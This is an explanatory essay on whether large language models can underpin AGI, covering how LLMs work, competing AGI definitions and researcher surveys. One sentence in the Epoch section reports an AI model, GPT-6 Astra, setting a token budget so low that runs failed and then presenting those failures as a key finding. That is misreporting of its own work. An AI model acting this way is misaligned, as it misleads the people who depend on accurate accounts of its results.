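# Whether Large Language Models Can Be the Basis of AGI, and How Uncertain Its Date and Cost Are

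## What language models, scaling and AGI are

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Most current LLMs are then trained further on images, human feedback and practice tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such networks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, though the exact threshold varies widely between definitions. Since about 2020, the leading AI companies have improved LLMs largely by scaling them, which means increasing the size of the network, its training data and its computing budget while keeping the same basic method. Researchers disagree about whether more scaling will produce AGI or whether AGI needs some further idea. Governments and companies have to plan without knowing who is right, when AGI might come or what it would cost.

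### How a language model learns

Software first splits text into tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words and punctuation marks. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. Developers can also turn patches of an image or slices of sound into tokens, so the same kind of network can handle text, images and sound.

The network is a very long series of multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that series. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. Given a stretch of text, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. During training, an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and the process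 repeats over billions or trillions of tokens. This stage is called pretraining. The training data can be so large because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label it.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³, operations. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade.

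Learning to predict text is usually thought to teach a machine about more than text, because good prediction needs more than grammar. To continue a sentence about the boiling point of water on a high mountain, for example, it helps to know some physics. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports a strong version of this view from Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks a machine that masters language gains a much broader capacity. Musser points out that people's other abilities don't depend on language in this way, since brain damage can take away someone's language but leave their mathematics and chess intact.

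### What developers add after pretraining

A freshly pretrained model only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations and then on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained in this way to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

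Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judges with an automatic check. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can test, such as code or a formal proof, and training makes the steps that led to successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Through trial and error, they can also find approaches that appear nowhere in their training text.

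Developers then place the model inside ordinary software, often called a harness, which runs it in a loop. The model proposes an action, and the software carries it out and returns the result as new tokens. A model used this way is called an agent. Its tools may include a web browser, a code interpreter or a whole desktop computer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a system that fills in online forms, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. GPT-3, by contrast, handled only text, could not use tools and struggled to multiply three-digit numbers (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, 2025).

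Agents can also work in teams. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The system did the research, design and coding, and assigned some agents to critique every word and others to check the claims against the sources.

Memory also depends mostly on the harness. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so anything it needs to remember must be stored outside the network, in notes or saved states. The harness made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts an agent in unfamiliar games where it must explore, infer the rules and work out the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. Astra scored 99.9% in a second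 harness that also preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, and 96.7% in that harness with its reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports ARC Prize's argument that the plain harness exposes a model's weaknesses and makes comparisons fairer. OpenAI replies that commercial developers fit the harness to the model. Both positions seem reasonable, since the score with the plain harness measures something close to the bare model, and the score with a fitted harness measures what a customer would use. But the two scores differ by 37 points, so a claim about what LLMs can or cannot do is incomplete unless it specifies the software around them.

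### How the idea of scaling arose, 2018 to 2022

The first GPT, which OpenAI trained in 2018, had 117 million parameters and did well on a range of language tests after a little extra training on each. GPT-2 followed in 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters and could attempt some of these tasks with no extra training. That year Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit more computation had for seventy years kept beating methods built on human knowledge of the task. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error fell along a smooth curve as its size, data and compute grew over several orders of magnitude. A formula fitted to such a curve is called a scaling law. GPT-3 came out a few months later and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its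 prompt.

The approach to scaling changed in 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, outperformed DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, trained on 300 billion, with about the same compute. Other researchers listed abilities that seemed to be absent in small models and present in large ones, although critics later attributed part of that pattern to how the tests were scored. By the end of the year, when ChatGPT appeared, some people in the field had concluded that most of the remaining work was scaling. The scaling laws did not establish this, because they forecast only prediction error, and nobody had a rule for which abilities appear at which level of error.

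### Definitions of AGI

The term "AGI" predates LLMs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition, written in the context of international security, of systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In the following decade, the researcher Ben Goertzel and others used the term to distinguish their goals from "narrow" AI such as chess programs. Generality is separate from skill. The first LLMs were general but rather bad at everything, while a pocket calculator has superhuman skill in one narrow area. Both generality and skill vary continuously, so any threshold for AGI is a choice.

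Four definitions of AGI matter for the rest of the subject. OpenAI's 2018 charter, a study by Negele and colleagues that RAND Europe published, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey of a standing panel of AI experts and forecasters, each use a definition based on jobs. The fourth definition, from *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is based on tests of mental abilities.

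| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, as quoted by METR | Humans (must outperform them) | Most economically valuable work | The system is highly autonomous |
| Negele and colleagues | Humans (matching is enough) | Most economically useful cognitive work | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The 90th-percentile professional of 2025 (must outperform) | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Commercially available; inference costs at most five times the equivalent human labour |
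| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities, each worth 10% | AGI means 100% |

These definitions differ widely. Suppose a system did 60% of the world's cognitive work as well as the people now doing it, and failed at the rest. It would be AGI by Negele and colleagues' definition but would fall far short of the Forecasting Research Institute's, which a system fails to meet if there is even one occupation it cannot do. The institute's definition is also the only one of the four that includes cost, so it would exclude a machine that could do every desk job but cost ten times the salary. A footnote in the same publication describes the question differently, as one about beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That version sets a higher standard of human performance but is vaguer about the tasks.

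Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% on their scale, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's results were very uneven, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The team weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and they say the score does not directly predict automation. For example, a firm might replace many of its staff with a system that scores 70%.

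Comparing AI with humans also requires choosing which humans to use. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that outperforming a randomly selected person is not very interesting, because employers hire specialists. Some writers avoid these questions by referring instead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, regardless of its design or how narrow its abilities are.

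### The claim that AGI has already arrived

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment article by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. They argued that current LLMs are already AGI. They first rejected requirements that no individual person meets. In their view, a general intelligence need not be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or surpass humanity. They then proposed judging machines by their behaviour, as people judge one another. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that when we assess other humans, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads".

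Erika Johnson describes three tiers of behaviour in the University of California's account of the article. The lowest is adequate conversation, which Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The second includes gold-medal olympiad performance, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. According to the article, frontier models had reached the first two tiers, which is more evidence than people require before crediting one another with general intelligence.

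They answer most of the familiar objections. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories. They compare models' lack of a body to Stephen Hawking's physical limits, which did not reduce his intelligence, and models' lack of their own goals to the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when someone consulted it. As for the vast amounts of text that models need, they argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that slow learning can end in real skill. An employer also wants to know how fast a new recruit will learn the job, and in that case the speed of learning is part of the ability being judged.

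Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the article had changed the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant robust competence across many environments, including new ones. They argue that benchmarks cannot establish such competence, because benchmarks isolate narrow skills and companies train towards them. They also argue that equal outputs do not imply equal abilities. In one experiment they cite, LLMs and people often gave news sources the same reliability ratings. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models tended to give a confident rating anyway.

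The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a purer version of this point in the comments at Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible input, could pass any typed test, and nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good argument against *defining* intelligence by behaviour, but a much weaker one against the definitions in the table above, most of which require only that the work gets done.

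The reply discounted AI solutions to open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős as fast recombination of known techniques. It is hard to dismiss the results that Genewein and colleagues list from later in 2026 in the same way. They include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. The reply's complaint about reliability outside curated tests has held up better.

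### One system under several definitions

Whether GPT-6 Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition. At the press briefing before its launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded from this exchange, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, that the term had become marketing.

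Astra easily meets the standard in the *Nature* article. Chen and his co-authors thought that earlier, weaker models had already met it, and OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

Current language models do not meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the regular work of their employer, the research group Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would have been sent back for revision or discarded. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models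 under test. One employer's tasks are a small sample, and the team had already dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. But the institute's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so models that fail at this kind of research work do not meet it.

It is unclear whether Astra meets the other definitions. Whether it matches people at "most" cognitive work depends on how one counts the work, and the Epoch results suggest it probably doesn't. Hendrycks and colleagues have published no score for Astra. Any score would depend partly on whether notes kept by a harness count as long-term memory, and they designed their tests to measure underlying abilities rather than ways of compensating for a missing one.

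Newer models have changed this assessment only a little. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found in November that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees. Mollick's own standard is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and he judged Fable 5.2 to be "almost" there. Fable 5.2's first version of the Auden course, a fifteen-week website with tests, was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until he complained.

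## What it would mean for language models to be the backbone of AGI

An agreed definition of AGI would settle when a system qualifies, but not what it has to be made of. People who call LLMs the backbone of AGI usually mean that an LLM will do most of its general thinking. Others use similar words for weaker claims. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that scaled-up versions of current systems will be at minimum "a key component" of AGI and could be "the entirety" of it, as The Hans India's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Backs Maximum AI Scaling in the Race to AGI* reports. A future system could easily confirm the weaker of these predictions and refute the stronger.

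A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), frames the dispute as whether scaling existing architectures will be enough or AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. Its description of the scaling view also includes tools, document retrieval, step-by-step reasoning and incremental improvements to the architecture. So someone who thinks bigger models will be enough and someone who thinks bigger models first need a proper memory both count as holding the scaling view.

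### Five separate claims

The claim that language models will be the backbone of AGI could mean at least five different things. The first four in the table are best read as rival accounts of how the first AGI will be built.

| Claim | True if | False if | Compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scaling alone:** present methods are enough | A larger system built by 2026 methods is AGI | The first AGI needs an ingredient that 2026 systems lack | None of the others |
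| **Known additions:** LLMs are enough with more reinforcement learning, memory, tools or agents | Such a system is AGI, and an LLM still does most of its general thinking | The missing ability needs a different kind of learner at the centre | None of the others |
| **One part:** AGI needs an LLM, but its core is something else | Another component does most of the thinking, and the system fails without an LLM | An LLM does most of the thinking, or AGI works without one | The complaint that LLMs take too much money and talent |
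| **Researcher:** LLMs find the design of AGI but are not in it | AGI contains no LLM, and its discovery depended on LLMs | AGI contains an LLM, or people find the design with little help | The view that LLMs are the wrong design |
| **Dead end:** LLMs lead nowhere and divert money and talent | AGI comes from other work, and would have come sooner without the rush to LLMs | LLMs form the core of AGI, or bring it closer in some other way | Milder forms of "one part" and "researcher" |

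At most one of the first four claims can be true, because each describes something different inside the machine. They would overlap if "enough" meant only "could eventually produce AGI". For example, scaling might be able to produce AGI by 2040, but a different design might do so in 2035.

LLMs can also do useful research whatever AGI turns out to contain. For example, they might design a better memory for the next LLM. The researcher claim is stronger because it also requires that the final design not include LLMs.

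The claim that LLMs are a dead end combines a judgment about their design with a complaint about resources, and a person can hold one without the other. François Chollet, who created the original ARC test, called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI in a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He estimated that OpenAI had set progress back by perhaps five to ten years by ending the open publication of frontier research and drawing resources towards LLMs. Yet he also expected that any good solution to his test would probably use some aspects of LLMs, which is consistent with thinking that the field spends too much on them.

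The computer scientist Yann LeCun takes a harder line, calling the expectation that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" in a lecture that Brown University (2026) describes. He said that hundreds of billions of dollars rest on this expectation. He also advises researchers not to work on LLMs, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* The complaint about resources is hard to check, because it depends on what people would have done otherwise. Some money has reached the alternatives. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that LeCun's company AMI Labs raised over $1 billion, as did Ineffable Intelligence, which wants to build intelligence from trial and error without human data. The excitement about LLMs may have made those sums easier to raise.

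LeCun's best-known statement, which Language Log quotes, is that human-level AI will not come from "just scaling up LLMs". This denies only that scaling alone is enough. To conclude that LLMs are a dead end, LeCun also has to show that nobody can add what is missing (a lasting memory, for example), that AGI can be built without an LLM as a component, and that LLMs won't do the decisive research that leads to their successor.

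Even if scaling alone cannot produce AGI, an LLM could still be its backbone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives scaling alone a 20% chance, known additions 40%, LLMs as one part 20%, the researcher claim 10% and everything else 10%. The first two add up to a 60% chance that an LLM is the backbone. If scaling alone is ruled out and the other chances grow in proportion, that figure falls only to 40/80, or 50%. The drop would probably be larger in practice, since most evidence against scaling alone also counts somewhat against known additions.

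### Where scaling ends and a new paradigm begins

Scaling keeps the basic method the same, so the claim that scaling alone is enough for AGI depends on which method was in use when the claim was made. In 2020 the method was little more than pretraining. Genewein and colleagues now describe a recipe that also includes several later stages of training, long reasoning when the model is used, retrieval and tools. The later training stages have begun to need as much compute as pretraining, or more. If a larger version of this recipe became AGI, a person who said in 2020 that scaling up GPT-3 was enough would have been wrong.

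Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that even the fuller recipe will not reach human-level AGI. They sort the possible remedies into evolutions and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that a large community is already working on with frontier-scale models, such as near-unlimited context, continual learning (lasting learning from experience after a system's release) and training to make decisions in interactive environments. Genewein and colleagues expect AGI to need some of these. Paradigm shifts are more drastic changes, such as completely new architectures or training procedures, and are likely to come when evolutions stop producing improvements. In these terms, the known-additions claim is that evolutions will be enough.

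This way of drawing the line depends partly on how many people work on a topic, which is a poor measure of how technically different the topic is. World models, which predict what will follow from an action, appear in both categories. Genewein and colleagues mention explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift, but discuss the integration of internal world models among the evolutions. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) instead counts both world models and search at the time of use as a paradigm shift. Two researchers could therefore agree on every technical fact about a future AGI and still disagree about whether a paradigm shift had produced it.

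*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) offers a more useful test, which is whether developers can address each limit of current models within the current paradigm or whether it is a structural gap that the paradigm cannot close. For example, if notes and saved states in the harness are enough for lasting learning, developers can add memory within the current paradigm. The gap is structural if lasting learning requires a network to keep changing its parameters without losing older skills, and no network of the present kind can do that. The test doesn't determine which limits are structural, but it narrows the debate to more specific questions.

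### Systems of agents as a known addition

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, defend a version of the known-additions claim. They deny that scaling a single model is the only path to AGI and propose systems of specialised agents that divide the work, with coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code as early examples. Their argument is mathematical and has two main steps.

The first step is called the Average Trap. A single model has one set of parameters, which is trained to minimize the average error over all tasks. If each task has its own best set, the shared one is a compromise. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and two equally important tasks, on which its errors are θ² and (θ − 2)². Two separate models, one for each task, could use θ = 0 and θ = 2 and make no errors. A single model does best at θ = 1, where its error on each task is 1. With more parameters, the penalty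 likewise grows with the distance between the shared parameters and each task's best ones, and with how steeply the errors rise in between.

The second step concerns data. With N training examples, a learner covering a space of D dimensions has an error roughly proportional to N^(−1/D). Halving that error takes 2^D times as much data, which is about a million times as much if D is 20, but only 32 times as much for a specialist whose task varies in 5 dimensions. A router has to send each problem to the right specialist, but Liao and colleagues calculate that, with enough data, specialisation reduces error by more than the router's mistakes add. They extend the argument to networks of agents that pass work to one another, and recommend placing a critic or judge after any long chain because mistakes can grow along the way.

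This argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The one-parameter model falls into the trap because it has to use the same number for both tasks, whereas a large network can behave quite differently on different inputs. The second step assumes a model large enough to fit all of its training data, and such a model escapes the trap on those data. The comparison also gives the specialists a world already divided into simple tasks, while the single model has to learn without that division. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that fully separate tasks are the best case for agents, and say the advantage shrinks gradually as tasks overlap. They also accept that a mixture of experts, a common design in which one network routes its inputs to specialised sub-networks, follows the same principle, so a single model can capture part of the benefit.

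Experience with real agents is mixed. Liao and colleagues concede that teams of agents often fail, and they blame the teams' design. They may be right, but without an independent measure of good design, any failure could be explained this way. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation in current teams is often superficial, and that the gains often come from working in parallel. Even if the mathematics held in full, it would not require the specialists to be LLMs. The mathematical argument is stronger as a case against scaling alone than as a case for known additions.

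*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2025) is harder to classify. Chang calls LLMs "necessary but insufficient". On this view, an LLM is a store of patterns that responds quickly and automatically, and AGI also needs a coordination layer to select the relevant patterns, check answers against the reasoning behind them, record commitments and manage debates between agents. In one of Chang's experiments, two examples in which a minus sign meant plus were enough to make every leading model tested answer "8 − 3" with 11.

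An engineer would see this layer as software around an LLM, which fits the known-additions claim. But Chang also places deliberate reasoning in the layer, outside the LLM, which would make the LLM one part of a system with a different core. I think the first reading fits better, because LLM agents do the debating in Chang's system. If LLMs also do most of the checking and selecting, they still do most of the reasoning.

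### Three hard cases

**An LLM that plans with a separately trained world model.** This system is a hybrid, so which claim was right depends on what the LLM does in it. If the LLM sets goals, proposes plans and consults the world model much as it would use a calculator, the known-additions claim was right. If a planner searches through the world model for a good course of action, and the LLM only turns requests into goals and results into sentences, the one-part claim was right. LeCun expects LLMs to have this smaller role, and told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language will serve as "an interface to a system that thinks". Meta's Cicero, which played the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2022, was similar in that a planning engine chose the moves and a language model wrote the messages to other players.

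In a more tightly connected system, it could be hard to tell which part does the reasoning. Removing a part to see what breaks is a poor test. GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 with a simpler harness, but few people would conclude that the harness did the reasoning. A better test would be to improve one part at a time and see which improvement helps on the widest range of tasks.

**LLM agents might discover a new architecture.** Nearly all current LLMs use a network design called the transformer, but the usual definition of an LLM doesn't require it. Genewein and colleagues list Mamba, which handles long inputs with less computation, among the evolutions. If the agents found a design like Mamba, and developers trained it first to predict text, the result would still be a language model, and the known-additions claim would be roughly right. If the new design learned in some other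 way and contained no LLM, the researcher claim would be right. In that case, the dead-end claim would be right about the design, but probably wrong that the work on LLMs had been wasted.

The news site Transformer suggests that such a discovery could make the conflict between scaling LLMs and building other architectures a "false dichotomy". That seems right about what to fund, although people would still have made opposite predictions about the design. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told the site that an LLM might invent a way to learn continually "because it's a researcher", but he doubts this will happen soon. People might also dispute who deserves credit. If agents ran thousands of experiments that a person had planned, both could reasonably be credited with the discovery. The researcher claim depends on whether people would have found the design about as soon without LLMs.

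Whether a transformer that learns mostly from video and trial and error counts as an LLM depends on the definition. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, would probably regard it as the same technology. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that LLMs "have little to do with language", since the same method can model any stream of tokens, even a series of actions. But the system isn't an LLM if the term means a network that first learns to predict text.

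Both sides would have a case. LeCun told Gamble that training on text alone would never produce human-level AI, and this system would be consistent with that. But if it predicted its video token by token, it would count against his further view that a machine has to learn an abstract representation of the world and make its predictions in that representation. The view that scaling alone is enough would be wrong, because the training method had changed. The view that language models need only known additions would be right only if video and trial and error count as additions to a language model, which is doubtful once they make up most of its training.

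There is no set share of text in the training data below which a model stops being a language model. Current LLMs are already trained on images as well as text, and with reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues count pretraining by reinforcement learning as a possible paradigm shift, so on their account the order of the training stages matters as well as their proportions. For this case, separate bets on the architecture and the training data would be better than a single bet.

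## What surveys and leading researchers say about scaling to AGI

The most quoted evidence of what researchers think about scaling is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of respondents called it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question covered every current approach, not just LLMs, and probably no more than about half of the survey's 475 participants answered it. News reports still often present the result as 475 researchers rejecting LLMs.

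### Who answered the AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) published the results in March 2025, in a report that 24 experienced researchers had worked on since summer 2024. Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research lab. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America.

Respondents chose which of the report's 17 themes to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose hype (covered in AAAI's chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*), and 31% chose embodied AI, which acts through a physical body. Readers can infer the turnout for two more themes because AAAI printed the percentages to two decimal places. Almost all of those percentages are consistent with 167 respondents on agents and 160 on ethics and safety, each about a third of the total.

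If turnout on the AGI questions fell within the same range, between about 147 and 261 people answered them, and between 112 and 199 of those doubted scaling. If 76% of all 475 respondents had doubted it, that would be 361 people. Even with only 147 answers, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so chance alone would not change the result much. The larger risk is that doubters were more likely to answer. If they were twice as likely as everyone else to choose the AGI theme, their share of the 475 would be about 61%. For their share to be only half, they would have to have been more than three times as likely. Most of AAAI's respondents therefore probably did doubt scaling, but 76% is not a reliable estimate of their share.

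Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* got both points wrong, reporting that 76% "out of the 475 AI researchers queried" doubted that scaling large language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* described the question correctly in its text, but its headline narrowed the question to language models.

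The doubters still saw a point in AGI research and thought its governance could not wait. The Decoder reports that 70% of respondents opposed halting research until safety mechanisms were in place, and that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% would prioritize an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

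### The result on symbolic methods

AAAI asked respondents who chose the reasoning theme how much symbolic AI a system would need to reason as well as a human. Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to explicit statements, as a chess program or a proof checker does. Of these respondents, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) adds that 84% thought neural networks alone would not be enough for AGI. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the prevailing view as a call for "a heavy dose of an older kind of AI".

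"50% symbolic" is hard to interpret. If an LLM writes a mathematical proof and a conventional program checks every step, the neural network does nearly all of the computation, but the guarantee that the proof is correct comes entirely from the symbolic program. The system could be 1% or 100% symbolic, depending on what one measures. The respondents may not have had a strict definition in mind. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results.

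The 84% result has a similar problem. Current agents already combine a neural network with code interpreters, search tools and automatic checks, so they are not neural networks alone. Someone could agree with the 84% and still expect an LLM with good tools and checks to become AGI.

### What the scaling question tests

The AAAI question tests only the first of the five claims about LLMs and AGI, that scaling alone is enough. An engineer who expects AGI from an LLM with a better memory could answer "unlikely", and so could LeCun, who thinks LLMs are the wrong design.

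A "likely" answer is ambiguous too, because "current AI approaches" includes much more than LLMs. A researcher who expects AGI to come from scaled-up reinforcement learning, with no language model in it, could answer "likely". The result therefore does not show how many respondents think an LLM will be the basis of AGI.

Other parts of the survey give hints about what respondents would prefer. In written comments on agents, many favoured modular systems in which LLMs play a part but do not dominate. This is close to the claim that AGI needs an LLM as one part. Research on new neural network architectures was rated important or very important for making models more factual by 73%, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. These answers support both ordinary additions to LLMs and research that could lead to a new paradigm.

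The wording is vague in other ways too. One person's "unlikely" might mean a 5% chance and another's 30%. The question set no date, and the field had no agreed definition of AGI. Johnson notes that in the month AAAI published its report, other researchers found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time. A respondent who accepted Turing's standard would have had good reason to think that AGI was close or already here.

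The survey is also old by the standards of the field. Respondents were judging the methods of early 2025, before the mathematical results and long-running agents of 2026. Models that write out long chains of reasoning were only a few months old when AAAI was finishing its report. According to one chapter, as of December 2024 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of simple facts.

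### What the 2026 panel adds

In April and May 2026, in the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. Their answers could have shown whether they were more worried about missing ideas or about shortages of chips and power, but the institute's summary of the wave doesn't include them.

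It does forecast whether AGI of any design will arrive. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with an exceptional forecasting record) both give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. This is compatible with AAAI's result, because a person can think that present methods fall short and that researchers will find what is missing.

This forecast is about what the panel will agree on, which is slightly different from whether AGI will exist. Someone might expect AGI to exist in 2090 but also expect most panellists to refuse to call it that. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport. According to comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected an earlier report after readers objected to its reading of a question about how panellists would judge an outcome. A forecaster who expects 20% of a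 panel to choose an outcome doesn't necessarily give that outcome a 20% chance.

The panel also shows how opinion about AI's impact changed after AAAI's survey. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale that ranks technologies by importance. The share of experts who rated a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, as the likeliest outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Most participants changed their forecasts little, with 74% staying within one point of their first. Because the question was about AI's impact, the results don't show whether AAAI's respondents became more optimistic about scaling in the same period.

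### Where leading researchers stand

Individual researchers often say what they think is missing, which makes them easier to place than the survey's respondents.

**Demis Hassabis** is near the middle of the range of views. In a 2026 podcast interview quoted by Transformer, he said that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation", and put the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%. An LLM could be the basis of AGI if no big idea is missing, and also if the missing idea is something like a lasting memory for LLMs.

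**Dario Amodei**, who runs Anthropic, is more confident. *Roadmap to AGI*, an online guide, reports his forecast that researchers would handle continual learning satisfactorily in 2026. His forecast is consistent with the claim that LLMs need only known additions to reach AGI. As of December 2026, models still store most of what they learn on the job in notes outside the network, so whether he was right depends largely on whether such notes count as continual learning.

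**Ilya Sutskever**, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that showed what larger networks and more computation could do. In late 2025 he called the years from 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and said the field was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He clearly rejects scaling alone, but leaves open whether the research will improve LLMs or replace them.

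**Yann LeCun** gives LLMs a smaller role than any other researcher in this section, as an interface to a system that does the thinking. He was already arguing before he left Meta in 2025 that scaling LLMs would not produce human-level AI.

According to *Roadmap to AGI*, **Richard Sutton** thinks real intelligence must learn while it is running, because the world is too complex to fit into one round of pretraining. This is consistent with his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which people often cite in support of scaling LLMs. The essay favoured general methods that exploit computation, and learning from experience can be one of them.

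**David Silver**, Sutton's former student, led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 to 2026. He then founded Ineffable Intelligence and wrote that generative language, video and code were "in good hands" without him, so he is pursuing another route to superintelligence without calling LLMs a failure.

**Gary Marcus**, a cognitive scientist, has criticised deep learning for years and wants to combine it with symbolic methods. His 2022 Nautilus essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, lists errors such as a system labelling an apple an iPod because a piece of paper on it said "iPod". **Yuan Cao**, formerly of DeepMind, also wants to combine LLMs with symbolic procedures. He compares an LLM to a net that always has small holes, however tightly it is woven, and doubts that LLMs alone can produce truly new ideas.

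Some prominent researchers have changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, who worked on AlexNet with Sutskever, told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer did. Sutskever's shift from scaling to research doesn't contradict Hinton's new view, because it concerns the method rather than the date.

The companies doing the most scaling are also paying for research into alternatives. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures. Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all have projects on world models. This suggests that these companies see a risk in relying on scaling alone, though it doesn't show that they expect scaling to fail.

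### How much weight these opinions deserve

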